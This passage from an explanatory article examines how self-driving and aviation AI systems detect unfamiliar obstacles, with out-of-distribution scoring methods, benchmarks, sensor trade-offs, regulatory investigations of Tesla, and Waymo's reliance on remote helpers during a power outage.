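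Regulators reply that introducing AI in the right order can reduce this drawback. In its roadmap, the FAA calls for introducing AI step by step, starting where a failure does the least harm, and Bailey quotes EASA as encouraging "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". A detector that only warns the pilots can meet a lower standard than one that lands the aircraft, because the crew can ignore a false warning. The FAA also accepts higher failure rates for small private aircraft than for airliners.

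The reply is convincing for airliners, which already land safely with radio beams and two pilots, so passengers lose little by waiting for a camera system. It is less convincing for small aircraft at airports without such beams, where one pilot currently lands by looking out of the window.

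## Detecting that an object is unknown

The approval method that EASA and Daedalean developed requires a monitor that detects when a camera image no longer resembles the training data. Such a monitor could also be useful in self-driving cars. If the software labeled a deer "unknown" instead of "pedestrian", the car could slow down or prompt a remote operator to look.

Most methods for detecting unknown objects compute one number that measures how unfamiliar an object, pixel or lidar point is, and flag anything beyond a threshold. They differ mainly in how they compute that number.

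### Scores from an existing classifier

In the simplest method, the software reports an object as unknown when its highest class probability is below a threshold, such as 0.5. This fails when an unfamiliar object gets a confident label. In the earlier softmax example, raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 gave "vehicle, 0.66", and so did scores of −3.0, −4.0 and −4.9.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score based on the total that softmax divides by. They call it the energy:

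E = −log Σₖ exp(oₖ),

where oₖ is the raw score for label k and a higher energy means a less familiar object. The first set of scores has a total of 11.2 and an energy of about −2.4. The second has a total of 0.076 and an energy of about 2.6. A threshold of 0 would therefore separate two objects that have identical probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also show why the probability hides the difference:

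log(highest probability) = E + highest raw score.

In the example, this gives −2.4 + 2.0 = −0.4 for the first object and 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4 for the second. The energy rises by exactly as much as the highest raw score falls, so the two changes cancel.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles received a photograph of a house number. Its highest probability was 0.99, nearly the same as the 1.0 for a familiar picture, but the energies were further apart, at −7.11 for the house number and −11.19 for the familiar picture. Both energies are far below 0, so engineers have to choose a threshold for each network. Liu and colleagues then tested six collections of unfamiliar pictures, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The highest-probability method accepted 51% of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar. The energy score, which requires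 no retraining, still accepted 33%.

Other methods measure how far an object is from the training examples. Before a network computes class scores, it describes each object by a list of numbers called features. One version, which *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes, scores an object by its distance to the k-th nearest training example:

d = ‖z − zₖ‖,

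where z is the object's list of features and zₖ is that example's list.

Suppose the features were simply length and height in metres, though real networks learn hundreds of less obvious ones. Pedestrians might cluster around (0.5, 1.7) and cars around (4.5, 1.5). A mattress lying flat, at (2.0, 0.3), is about 2.1 from the pedestrians and 2.8 from the cars. Most pedestrians are much closer than that to other pedestrians. Measuring the distance to the tenth-nearest training example, rather than the nearest, prevents one mislabelled mattress from making every mattress look familiar. The method can still fail, because a network trained only to tell cars from pedestrians may have no feature that separates a mattress from the road.

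### Training on artificial outliers

Engineers can also show a network examples of unfamiliar things during training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Outlier exposure trains the network to give every label the same probability when it receives an outlier, so with four labels each would get 0.25. Energy-based training adds a penalty instead:

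max(0, E_known − a)² + max(0, b − E_outlier)².

The penalty is zero when known objects have energies below a and outliers have energies above b. If a is −5 and b is 0, a known object with an energy of −2.4 adds 2.6² ≈ 6.8 to the penalty, and an outlier with an energy of 2.6 adds nothing. In Liu and colleagues' tests on pictures, this training cut the share of unfamiliar pictures that passed as familiar to about 3%, compared with 9% for outlier exposure.

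Their outliers came from a huge collection of web pictures. There is no comparable collection of lidar scans of unexpected objects on roads, so researchers create artificial outliers. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts with an ordinary scan and selects a random patch of road. It spreads a smooth random pattern over the patch, raises the points where the pattern is highest, and labels the largest resulting lump "unknown". The lump doesn't represent any particular kind of object, so the network cannot simply memorise one.

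Driving datasets also contain real objects outside the label set, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, but these work much worse on their own as training outliers. A network trained with them as its only outliers scored 2% on average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall), compared with 67% for training on the artificial lumps alone. Adding the real objects to the lumps and treating them as certainly unknown lowered the score to 11%, while treating them as only probably unknown raised it to 74%. A network trained on bins probably learns to detect bins rather than unknown objects in general. The lumps all rise from the road surface, so they may not prepare a network for a hanging chain or a hole.

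In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to paint unusual objects, such as penguins, into street photographs. ChatGPT supplied the list of objects. The generator sometimes painted another car, or nothing at all, instead of the requested object, so a second program checked each result and corrected the box and label. The researchers then trained ordinary detectors with one extra class for all unknown objects.

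Their method, SynOE-OD, addresses a weakness of many earlier ones, which score only the boxes that a detector has already drawn.

### Comparing objects with text

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, use CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, to judge objects that a lidar detector has found. CLIP can turn a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian" into a list of numbers. Kösel and colleagues train a small additional network that converts the lidar features of each known object into a list close to that of its sentence. In use, the software compares a new object with the sentences for all the known classes:

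score = ‖v‖ × the largest of cos(v, tᵢ),

where v is the object's list, tᵢ is the list for class i, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A low score means that no sentence fits. Unlike a detector that searches for whatever a user types, this method needs no name for the unknown object, and it needs no examples of unknown objects for training.

Kösel and colleagues tested ALOOD on nuScenes, using as unknowns nine kinds of object that the dataset's usual label set leaves out. An older method, which trains on stretched and shrunken copies of known objects, let fewer unknowns pass at the usual threshold than ALOOD did with one version of the underlying detector, but ALOOD did much better with another version. ALOOD also judges only objects that the detector has already put a box around.

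### What the tests contain

*SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a public test by Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), has two parts. RoadAnomaly consists of 100 photographs from the web, each showing at least one object that fits none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a common training dataset. RoadObstacle consists of 327 photographs of roads with objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on them. In this part, programs must find anything on the road that a car should not drive over, whether or not its class is familiar. Chan and colleagues added this task partly because it is often unclear whether an object counts as unfamiliar; a rickshaw, for example, is somewhat like a car. They keep the correct answers secret so that researchers cannot tune their programs to them.

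CODA collects unusual objects from existing driving datasets. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) compare datasets and report that CODA's original version has 1,500 images with boxes around the objects. They point out that some of these objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in a detector's training images. CODA therefore tests whether a detector can find objects outside its label set, which is easier than finding objects absent from its training images.

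Nekrasov and colleagues built STU, a lidar dataset that includes 70 recordings with unexpected objects on the road. Of these, 51 form the secret test set. The researchers came across the objects in two recordings by chance, including a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, they placed objects such as chairs, surfboards and a computer monitor on quiet roads, with a spotter at each end to watch for traffic.

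Two of STU's scoring rules make the task easier than driving:

- It counts only objects within 50 metres that return more than five lidar points. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop, so a good score does not show that the car would detect freeway debris in time.
- It ignores parking meters, utility boxes and similar objects that were in the training data without a label. Programs often flag these, and in a real car each would be a false alarm.

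### How well the best methods do

Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold so that the program flags 95% of the points on unknown objects, then calculate

false-alarm rate = ordinary points flagged ÷ all ordinary points.

Liu et al. and Kösel et al. use the same abbreviation, FPR95, for the reverse measure. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar objects and report the share of unknown objects that pass as familiar. That threshold also flags one familiar object in 20 as unknown, so on a street with 40 cars and pedestrians in view, the software would misreport about two of them.

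The table gives results on STU's hidden test set. An ensemble is a group of trained networks, and disagreement between them is treated as a sign that an object is unknown. The last column is not among the published scores but can be calculated from them.

| Method | Average precision (points) | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Unknown objects found | Reported objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
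| Highest raw class score | 1% | 81% | 26% | about 1% |
| Ensemble | 5% | 58% | 17% | about 8% |
| Neural Distribution Prior (2026) | 61% | 3.3% | 26% | about 40% |

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes its 61% as more than ten times the previous best. It does not compare against *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an earlier method from the same research group that was also tested on STU, so the improvement may be smaller.

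The new method finds no more whole objects than the simplest method, but far fewer of its reports are false. The share of objects found probably understates how often objects are detected, because an object normally counts as found only if the flagged points cover it fairly accurately. The program might outline a chair badly and still give the car some warning.

A false-alarm rate of 3.3% is also high when almost all the points in a scan are ordinary. Suppose a scan has 100,000 ordinary points and 50 points on a bucket. The program flags about 48 of the bucket's points and 3,300 ordinary ones, so only about one flagged point in 70 is on the bucket. Engineers would have to choose a stricter threshold and accept more misses.

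For camera images, Ilyas and colleagues compared SynOE-OD with an ordinary detector and VOS, an older method that creates artificial outliers as lists of features instead of pictures. For the ordinary detector, they counted every box as a report of an unknown object. Each cell gives the unknown objects found, followed by the false reports.

| Test | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector | VOS | SynOE-OD |
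|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 144 | 16 / 17 | 474 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 6,772 | 291 / 2,359 | 419 / 1,222 |
| Lost and Found | 1,928 | 553 / 3,932 | 334 / 921 | 1,245 / 2,565 |

SynOE-OD found 85% of the objects in RoadObstacle, while VOS found 3%. This supports the argument that a detector must learn to draw boxes around unknown objects. But accuracy on familiar objects fell slightly, from 42.2 to 40.6 on a standard 100-point scale. SynOE-OD did less well on RoadAnomaly, where the web photographs look less like its training data and often show groups of objects, such as a flock of sheep.

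OoDIS is a test that scores objects separately and includes the RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly pictures. The best versions of SynOE-OD reached an average precision of 57.6% on RoadObstacle, where the previous best was 48.5%, and 29.4% on RoadAnomaly, where the previous best was 22.7%.

### Asking a video model what is unusual

Video language models take images from a video and answer a question about them in words. In principle, such a model could recognise that a scene is strange without a special score. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of these models on 1,709 dashcam clips, about half of which show a collision. The others show events such as vehicles going out of control, animals on the road and flooding. Each model received 16 images per clip and five differently worded questions.

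Manalu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 whether each clip showed something unusual or dangerous. It answered yes for 97.8% of the clips but correctly explained what was happening in only 46.5%, the best explanation score of any model on any question. When they simply asked what was unusual, GPT-5 was right for 20%. Seven models that other researchers had trained specially on driving data averaged 10% at most.

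The 97.8% is weak evidence that the models can detect unusual events, because every clip contains one and a program that always answered yes would score 100%. The same prompt also asked "What unusual or dangerous event is happening in this scene?", which implied that the answer was yes. The test does not measure how often the models would raise false alarms on an ordinary drive.

The wrong explanations are more informative:

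- A motorbike rode towards the camera against the traffic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did not mention it and reported that a white car was making an illegal U-turn, though the car was driving normally.
- A pedestrian stepped in front of the car at night. InternVL3.5 described a cyclist without lights.
- A car drove into the side of a tram. GLM-4.1V-Thinking called it a likely near-collision.
- A motorcyclist hit the door of a parked car as it opened. LLaVA-Next-Video described a car running a red light and hitting another car.

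Some of these errors would matter more on the road than others. Braking for the imaginary cyclist would also have protected the pedestrian, but braking for the imaginary U-turn might not have helped with the motorbike. Both were marked wrong by another language model, whose decisions agreed closely with people's in a sample.

Manalu and colleagues also repeated the test on clips in which the event took up less than half the time, using only images of the event. GPT-5's average over the five questions rose from 34% to 38%, so the images of uneventful driving had not caused most of its errors. It did slightly worse on the question of what was unusual, and Manalu and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see normal traffic to judge what departs from it. The version of GPT-5 they tested dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

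*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* found that models given a narrow task often omitted hazards that they reported when asked an open-ended question. The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenarios than in medical ones. In a trial of 24 scenarios, a second model given an open-ended question reported every hazard the first had omitted. A car could use a second model this way, but written scenarios do not test whether a model can find hazards in images.

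### Why almost every alarm would be false

Serious unknown obstacles are rare, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a car's software checks ten images a second and wrongly raises an alarm on one ordinary image in 10,000. Then

10 × 3,600 ÷ 10,000 = 3.6 false alarms an hour.

If an unknown obstacle appears once in 1,000 hours of driving, the detector raises about 3,600 false alarms for each real one, even if it never misses an obstacle. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 36 million images. Ordinary test scores don't show this problem because unknown objects are much more common in the tests than on the road. Every image in RoadAnomaly contains at least one.

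The consequences of an alarm depend on how the car responds. Easing off the accelerator 3.6 times an hour would annoy passengers, but braking hard that often would eventually cause a rear-end collision.

Requiring two alarms in a row greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. The chance of two consecutive errors is one in 100 million, which gives one false alarm in about 2,800 hours. The car would meet about three real obstacles in that time, so roughly three in four alarms would be real.

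Requiring two alarms in a row also delays real warnings. If the detector flags a real obstacle in only half the images, it needs two images on average to produce one alarm, but six to produce two in a row. The extra four images take 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 12 metres.

Many errors are not independent, however. A statue at the kerb or a patch of fresh asphalt looks the same in the next image. Suppose that one false alarm in 100 has a lasting cause of this kind:

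| Rule | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 3.6 an hour | 1 in 3,600 |
| Two in a row, all errors independent | 1 in 2,800 hours | 3 in 4 |
| Two in a row, 1 error in 100 persists | 1 in 28 hours | 1 in 37 |

Requiring five or ten consecutive images would hardly change the last line, for the same reason that more images did not fix the runway detector. A different kind of evidence can help. Lidar can show that fresh asphalt is flat, and a fleet can record where the statue stands so that later cars ignore it. But that record could also suppress the alarm when something dangerous appears in the same place.

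### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

The main objection to this approach is that a car needs to detect what is dangerous, and being unlike the training data is neither necessary nor sufficient for being dangerous. A motorbike travelling the wrong way down the road can kill someone, even though the motorbike, its rider and the road are all familiar. A rubbish bin of a new design is unfamiliar but harmless on the pavement.

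Manalu and colleagues' results illustrate the first half of the objection. In their breakdown by type of event, one smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, did far better when the hazard was a strange object than when it was a familiar one doing something wrong. It was right in 63% of its answers about animals on the road, but in under 2% of those about cars driving against the traffic. These figures come from only 12 animal clips and 36 wrong-way clips, and the test concerned the model's descriptions rather than an unfamiliarity score.

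One response is to look for unfamiliar objects only where they could do harm. Nekrasov and colleagues define anomalies as objects that may endanger the car, especially those on the driving surface, and Chan and colleagues' obstacle task excludes everything outside the road. Limiting detection to the road excludes a bin on the pavement, but it still flags a harmless plastic bag in the lane and misses an unfamiliar animal at the roadside that is about to run out.

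Supporters can also reply that no single detector has to find every danger. Ordinary tracking and prediction should deal with the motorbike, and an unfamiliarity score only has to cover objects for which those tools are unreliable. If the software has never encountered a kind of object, its estimates of the object's size, speed and next movement are less reliable, even if the object is harmless. This is the better defence, and it supports a modest use of the score. An alarm is a good reason to leave more room, ask a remote operator, or save the recording so that engineers can add the object to the training data, but too many alarms are false to justify braking hard.

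Chan and colleagues' obstacle task goes further because, in principle, it includes any obstacle on the road, whether familiar, like a child, or unfamiliar, like a tree stump. But they chose only unfamiliar obstacles for their pictures, so a high score does not show that a program would detect a child.

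## Avoiding obstacles without identifying them

Instead of checking whether an object is familiar, software can keep the car out of any space that something else fills. The argument for this approach has two premises and a conclusion:

- A car hits an object only if both are in the same place at the same time.
- Sensors can measure which places are filled without identifying what fills them.
- Therefore, a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is.

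This works well for a sofa in the middle of a lane, but less well for some other objects.

### A bag, a hole and a child

A plastic bag and a rock of the same size fill the same amount of space, so a car could avoid both without identifying either. But that doesn't mean it should brake hard for both when another car is close behind. The software also needs to estimate how solid the object is. It doesn't need to identify the object for this, since a bag usually flutters when a truck passes and a rock doesn't, though a bag with a brick in it may lie as still as the rock.

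The premise about collisions doesn't cover holes, which are dangerous because they are empty. A hole's depth is also hard to measure from a distance. Suppose a lidar 2 metres above the road approaches a pit that starts 20 metres ahead and is 4 metres long. The steepest pulse that clears the near edge hits the far wall only 40 cm below the road surface, so a half-metre trench and a three-metre pit produce the same echoes. Software can treat any gap in the echoes from the road as an obstacle, but wet asphalt also returns few echoes, so this rule causes false alarms after rain.

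Sensors measure where an obstacle is now, but avoiding a collision depends on where it will be when the car arrives, which can be hard to predict without identifying it. For example, a small child and a post of equal height may both be standing still at the kerb, 27 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. In the two seconds before the car reaches them, the post will stay where it is, but a child running at 3 metres per second could move up to 6 metres, possibly into the car's lane. Software that doesn't identify objects could assume that anything the size of a child might run, but the car would then have to drive very slowly past every row of bollards.

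A car can therefore avoid objects without identifying them if they are solid, rise above the road, and either stay still or keep moving as they are. These include many of the objects that confuse classifiers, such as fallen ladders and overturned trucks. For other objects, the car still needs to know something about what they are.

### How occupancy mapping works

Occupancy mapping divides the space around the car into small cells and gives each one a probability p of being filled. In the classic version, the software stores this as

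L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

because it can then update a cell by simple addition. A cell starts at p = 0.5, or L = 0. Suppose each lidar echo from the cell adds 0.85, and each pulse that passes through it subtracts 0.41. After three echoes L is 2.55, so p is 0.93. It then takes seven pulses passing through the cell to bring p back below 0.5.

At ten scans a second, those seven pulses take 0.7 seconds, so a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second would leave a 3.5-metre tail of cells still marked as filled. To prevent this, many systems also estimate a velocity for each filled cell by comparing successive scans, and use it to move the probability forward. The velocity also helps predict where an object will go, but it is zero for a child who has not started running.

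Cells hidden behind a truck receive no pulses and stay at 0.5, so the software can distinguish them from empty cells and allow for someone stepping out from behind the truck.

Capturing small objects requires small cells, which take a lot of computing. A space 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 4 metres high contains 5 million cells with 20 cm sides, or 40 million with 10 cm sides. The addition rule also assumes that each echo is independent evidence. Steam from a manhole can return echoes in scan after scan, which will raise the map's estimated probability that something solid is there to nearly 100%.

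A camera can't measure filled space directly, so a trained network has to estimate it from the images. Tesla presented such a network in 2022. It doesn't need a label for each object, but it learned from examples, so it may still mistake the space an unfamiliar object occupies for empty space. The premise that sensors can measure filled space without recognising anything therefore holds better for lidar than for cameras.

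### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | Measures directly | Software must infer | Objects that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | distance and direction | speed, in most models | thin chains, clean glass, mirrored or very dark surfaces |
| Radar | distance, and speed towards or away from the car | detailed shape | foam and dry wood, or a stopped truck among echoes from signs and bridges |
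| Camera | colour, brightness and direction | distance and speed | painted walls, unlit debris, a pale truck against a bright sky |

Radar is poor at detecting shape because its resolution is coarse. If a radar can separate only objects that are at least 1° apart, it will show two objects 100 metres away as one unless they are at least about 1.7 metres apart. A stalled car and the sign above it may merge into one echo, and software that ignores stationary echoes will then ignore the car.

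One type of sensor can often detect what another misses. Lidar can detect a foam wall painted to look like a road, which may fool a camera and return only a weak radar echo. But some objects are hard for two types of sensor to detect. Visible light and laser pulses both pass through clean glass, so a sheet of it standing in the road can be nearly invisible to cameras and lidar.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

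Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relies on cameras. The company argues that people drive using their eyes, and that roads, signs and signals are designed for human vision. Cameras are also cheap enough to install in millions of cars, which then give the software more examples of rare objects to learn from. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2025 that lidar and radar make driving less safe because the software has to choose between sensors when their readings conflict.

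Waymo argues that cameras, lidar and radar fail in different conditions, so each can cover for the others. This matters more in a driverless car, where no driver can take over when low sun blinds a camera. According to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* (2026), Sterling Anderson, who ran Tesla's Autopilot programme in its early years, similarly argues that radar measures relative speed directly and keeps working in dense fog, glare and dust. Anderson is now chief product officer at General Motors, which plans to sell a car with all three sensors in 2028, so he has a commercial interest too.

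As Musk objected, disagreement between sensors is a real engineering problem. Suppose two sensors each independently miss one obstacle in 100. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only one in 10,000 but brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If it brakes only when both agree, it avoids most of the false alarms but misses about two obstacles in 100.

Instead of using either rule, software can add up the evidence from every sensor in an occupancy map and give more weight to the more reliable sensors. In fog, a camera image with no visible obstacle should count for much less than a strong radar echo. To apply this weighting, the software has to recognise that fog is degrading the camera image. A camera-only car needs the same ability to warn its driver.

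US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system can detect when its cameras are impaired. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering about 3.2 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that the cameras were impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

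Tesla started work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By its own analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, so the true number may be higher.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document's contents are not public. NHTSA also asked about "direct photon counting", which Tesla has promoted as a way to cope with glare by using the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture.

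The investigation is evidence that Tesla's system performs badly in poor visibility, but it doesn't prove that cars need radar. The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect the reduced visibility and warn the driver in time, which a better camera-only system might fix. The count of nine crashes also means little without the number of miles driven in fog and glare, where human drivers crash too.

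In a more recent crash, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, past cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on. This crash is harder to interpret because investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has shown that the cameras' view was impaired.

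Crash rates for whole fleets can't settle the dispute either. Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for the average American driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. But robotaxi companies must report contacts that an ordinary driver might never mention, and Tesla and its competitors differ in their software, maps and remote staff. Extra sensors don't guarantee a good response. Uber's car in Tempe had working lidar, radar and cameras, and detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before hitting her.

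A fairer comparison would use cars with all three sensors to record the same roads in clear weather, fog, glare and darkness, with unfamiliar objects among the obstacles. Engineers would then train one system on all the data and, separately, another on the camera images alone, because a system trained with lidar would do badly without it. They would count each system's missed obstacles and false alarms at the distance the car needs to stop. NHTSA has asked Tesla for some of this information, including how far away its sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

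### Driving models that reason in language

No sensor can measure whether a ladder on the truck ahead is loose and about to fall. Some developers are trying to add this kind of judgement with models that take in camera images, describe the situation in words and then output a path. Waymo's slower vision-language component serves a similar purpose. Nvidia's 2025 paper on its Alpamayo-R1 model reports that the model's planning was up to 12% more accurate in difficult cases than that of a version that output only a path.

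A model takes time to write out its reasoning, and a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres in two seconds. AutoVLA, a research model, can skip the written reasoning in easy scenes, but a scene may look easy because the model has missed the hazard. The reasoning can also be wrong. In Manalu and colleagues' test, GPT-5's explanations were wrong for more than half of the dashcam clips.

ExceptionDrive tests whether such models avoid hazards. Luo and colleagues began with 850 ordinary street scenes from nuScenes and 21 kinds of hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind something. A vision-language model selected 3,446 suitable combinations, and an image editor added each hazard, changing the rest of the picture as little as possible. Of the resulting images, 3,181 passed a quality check. People inspected 168 of these and accepted 163.

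Each planning program received the original and the edited scene with the same driving command and the same record of the car's recent movement. Any change in its path should therefore be a response to the hazard. Since stopping and steering around may both be safe, Luo and colleagues did not compare the path with a single correct answer. They marked the area to avoid and gave each path a clearance score:

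score = 0 if the path enters the area; otherwise distance ÷ required distance, up to 1.

A path that passes half a metre from a hazard when the rule requires one metre scores 0.5.

| Planner | Uses a language model | Paths entering the hazard area | Average clearance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | no | 78% | 0.21 |
| Impromptu VLA | yes | 79% | 0.20 |
| LightEMMA | yes | 80% | 0.19 |
| VAD | no | 80% | 0.14 |
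| AutoVLA | yes | 82% | 0.10 |
| OmniDrive | yes | 83% | 0.10 |
| DrivoR | no | 92% | 0.05 |

The language models had no clear advantage. ST-P3, a 2022 planner that uses no language, did slightly better than all four of them. Impromptu VLA had trained on video clips chosen for unusual road situations, but 79% of its paths still entered the hazard area. It changed its paths more than any other planner did, so it was responding to the edited pictures, but usually not in a way that avoided the hazard. All seven planners changed their paths more along the road than sideways, which suggests that they adjusted speed more than steering.

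The programs planned a path from a recorded scene and could not correct it as the car got closer, so they may have performed worse than they would on the road. They may also have relied on the record of the car's recent movement, which still showed normal driving.

In a second experiment, a language model chose one of five responses, such as stopping or yielding. Working alone, it chose acceptably in 52% of cases. This rose to 71% when another model first described the hazard and recommended a response, and the share of responses that were not cautious enough fell from 46% to 29%. But the second model received the list of hazard types used in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a hazard that wasn't on the list. Luo and colleagues also did not report how often the advice would make a car stop needlessly.

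### Slowing and stopping

When software can't determine what an object is or what it will do, the simplest fallback is to slow down. A car that can detect an obstacle at distance d is travelling slowly enough if

v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ d,

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its braking. If the car can detect a dark tyre only 20 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², it should drive no faster than about 30 mph. Slowing down is much less useful if the car then drives into deep water anyway.

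A car can also stop completely. Engineers call the safest state available to a car that can't continue a "minimal risk condition", which typically means being parked at the side of the road. Reaching it can require the abilities that have just failed, because the car has to find a clear place to stop. Stopping in the lane avoids that problem but can block an ambulance.

### Asking a remote human

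A stopped car can send its camera images to a person, who may recognise an unusual object immediately. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes how seven American companies use such staff. The staff usually answer a question or suggest a route, and the software still drives the car. None of the companies would disclose how often their cars need help.

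Waymo reported that messages between its cars and remote staff take an average of 150 milliseconds one way for its American staff and 250 for those in the Philippines. This delay hardly matters if the car is stationary, but at 30 mph the car travels more than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, and it travels farther before the reply arrives. A remote human therefore cannot help with an object that the car will hit in one second.

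Remote workers can also be wrong. Waymo says its software can reject their suggestions, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation of a case in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

Waymo has about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, which can work if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars needed help at once after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

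Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but that the requests created a backlog. The cars waited in the road for answers. If 700 cars send requests at about the same time and 35 workers each take a minute per request, the last car waits 20 minutes.

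The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) instead cites nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. This is more plausible because one car can stop several times, and 1,500 cars would be about half of Waymo's national fleet. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

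Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, because the software generated the requests that overwhelmed the staff. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also reduces human checking of the cars' decisions. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the staff may have needed to move them in a particular order instead of treating each request separately.

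Tesla also lets its remote staff drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph. In January 2026, the safety monitor in a robotaxi that had stopped on an Austin street asked for help with navigation. A remote driver took over, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph, according to Tesla's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The car had no passengers and the report lists no injuries. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* describes a similar crash in July 2025, when a remote driver drove up a kerb and into a metal fence, and the monitor on board suffered minor injuries. Electrek (2026) counts a later crash in Houston as the third with a remote operator.

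A person in the driver's seat would almost certainly have recognised the barricade and the fence. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told WIRED that the crashes raise questions about how much the remote drivers could see and how long the delay was. At 9 mph, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 1.2 metres to the stopping distance. While a person steers, the car's own software could still map filled space and brake for anything solid, because it would not need to identify the obstacle as a barricade. Tesla has not said whether such a safeguard was active in either Austin crash.

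## How much evidence shows that rare objects are handled

Suppose a loose horse appears in front of a robotaxi once in 10 million miles. A fleet that has driven 50 million miles has met about five. If its cars avoided all five, engineers still know little about how reliably they avoid horses, because a car that hits one horse in three would avoid five in a row about 13% of the time. The same record contains millions of encounters with parked cars, so it is much better evidence of how the fleet handles those.

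### Miles without a failure

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for judging a record with no failures in it. If a failure happens at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so

miles needed = 3 ÷ r.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one. If the failure happens once, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

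Deaths are about this rare, at 1.10 per 100 million miles on American roads in 2019, including those caused by drunk drivers and speeders, according to slides by Koopman (2023). A 10-million-mile test would therefore probably pass without a death even if the cars were no safer than human drivers. Injuries are easier to test for. RAND, an American research institute, gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule requires only 3.9 million miles without one.

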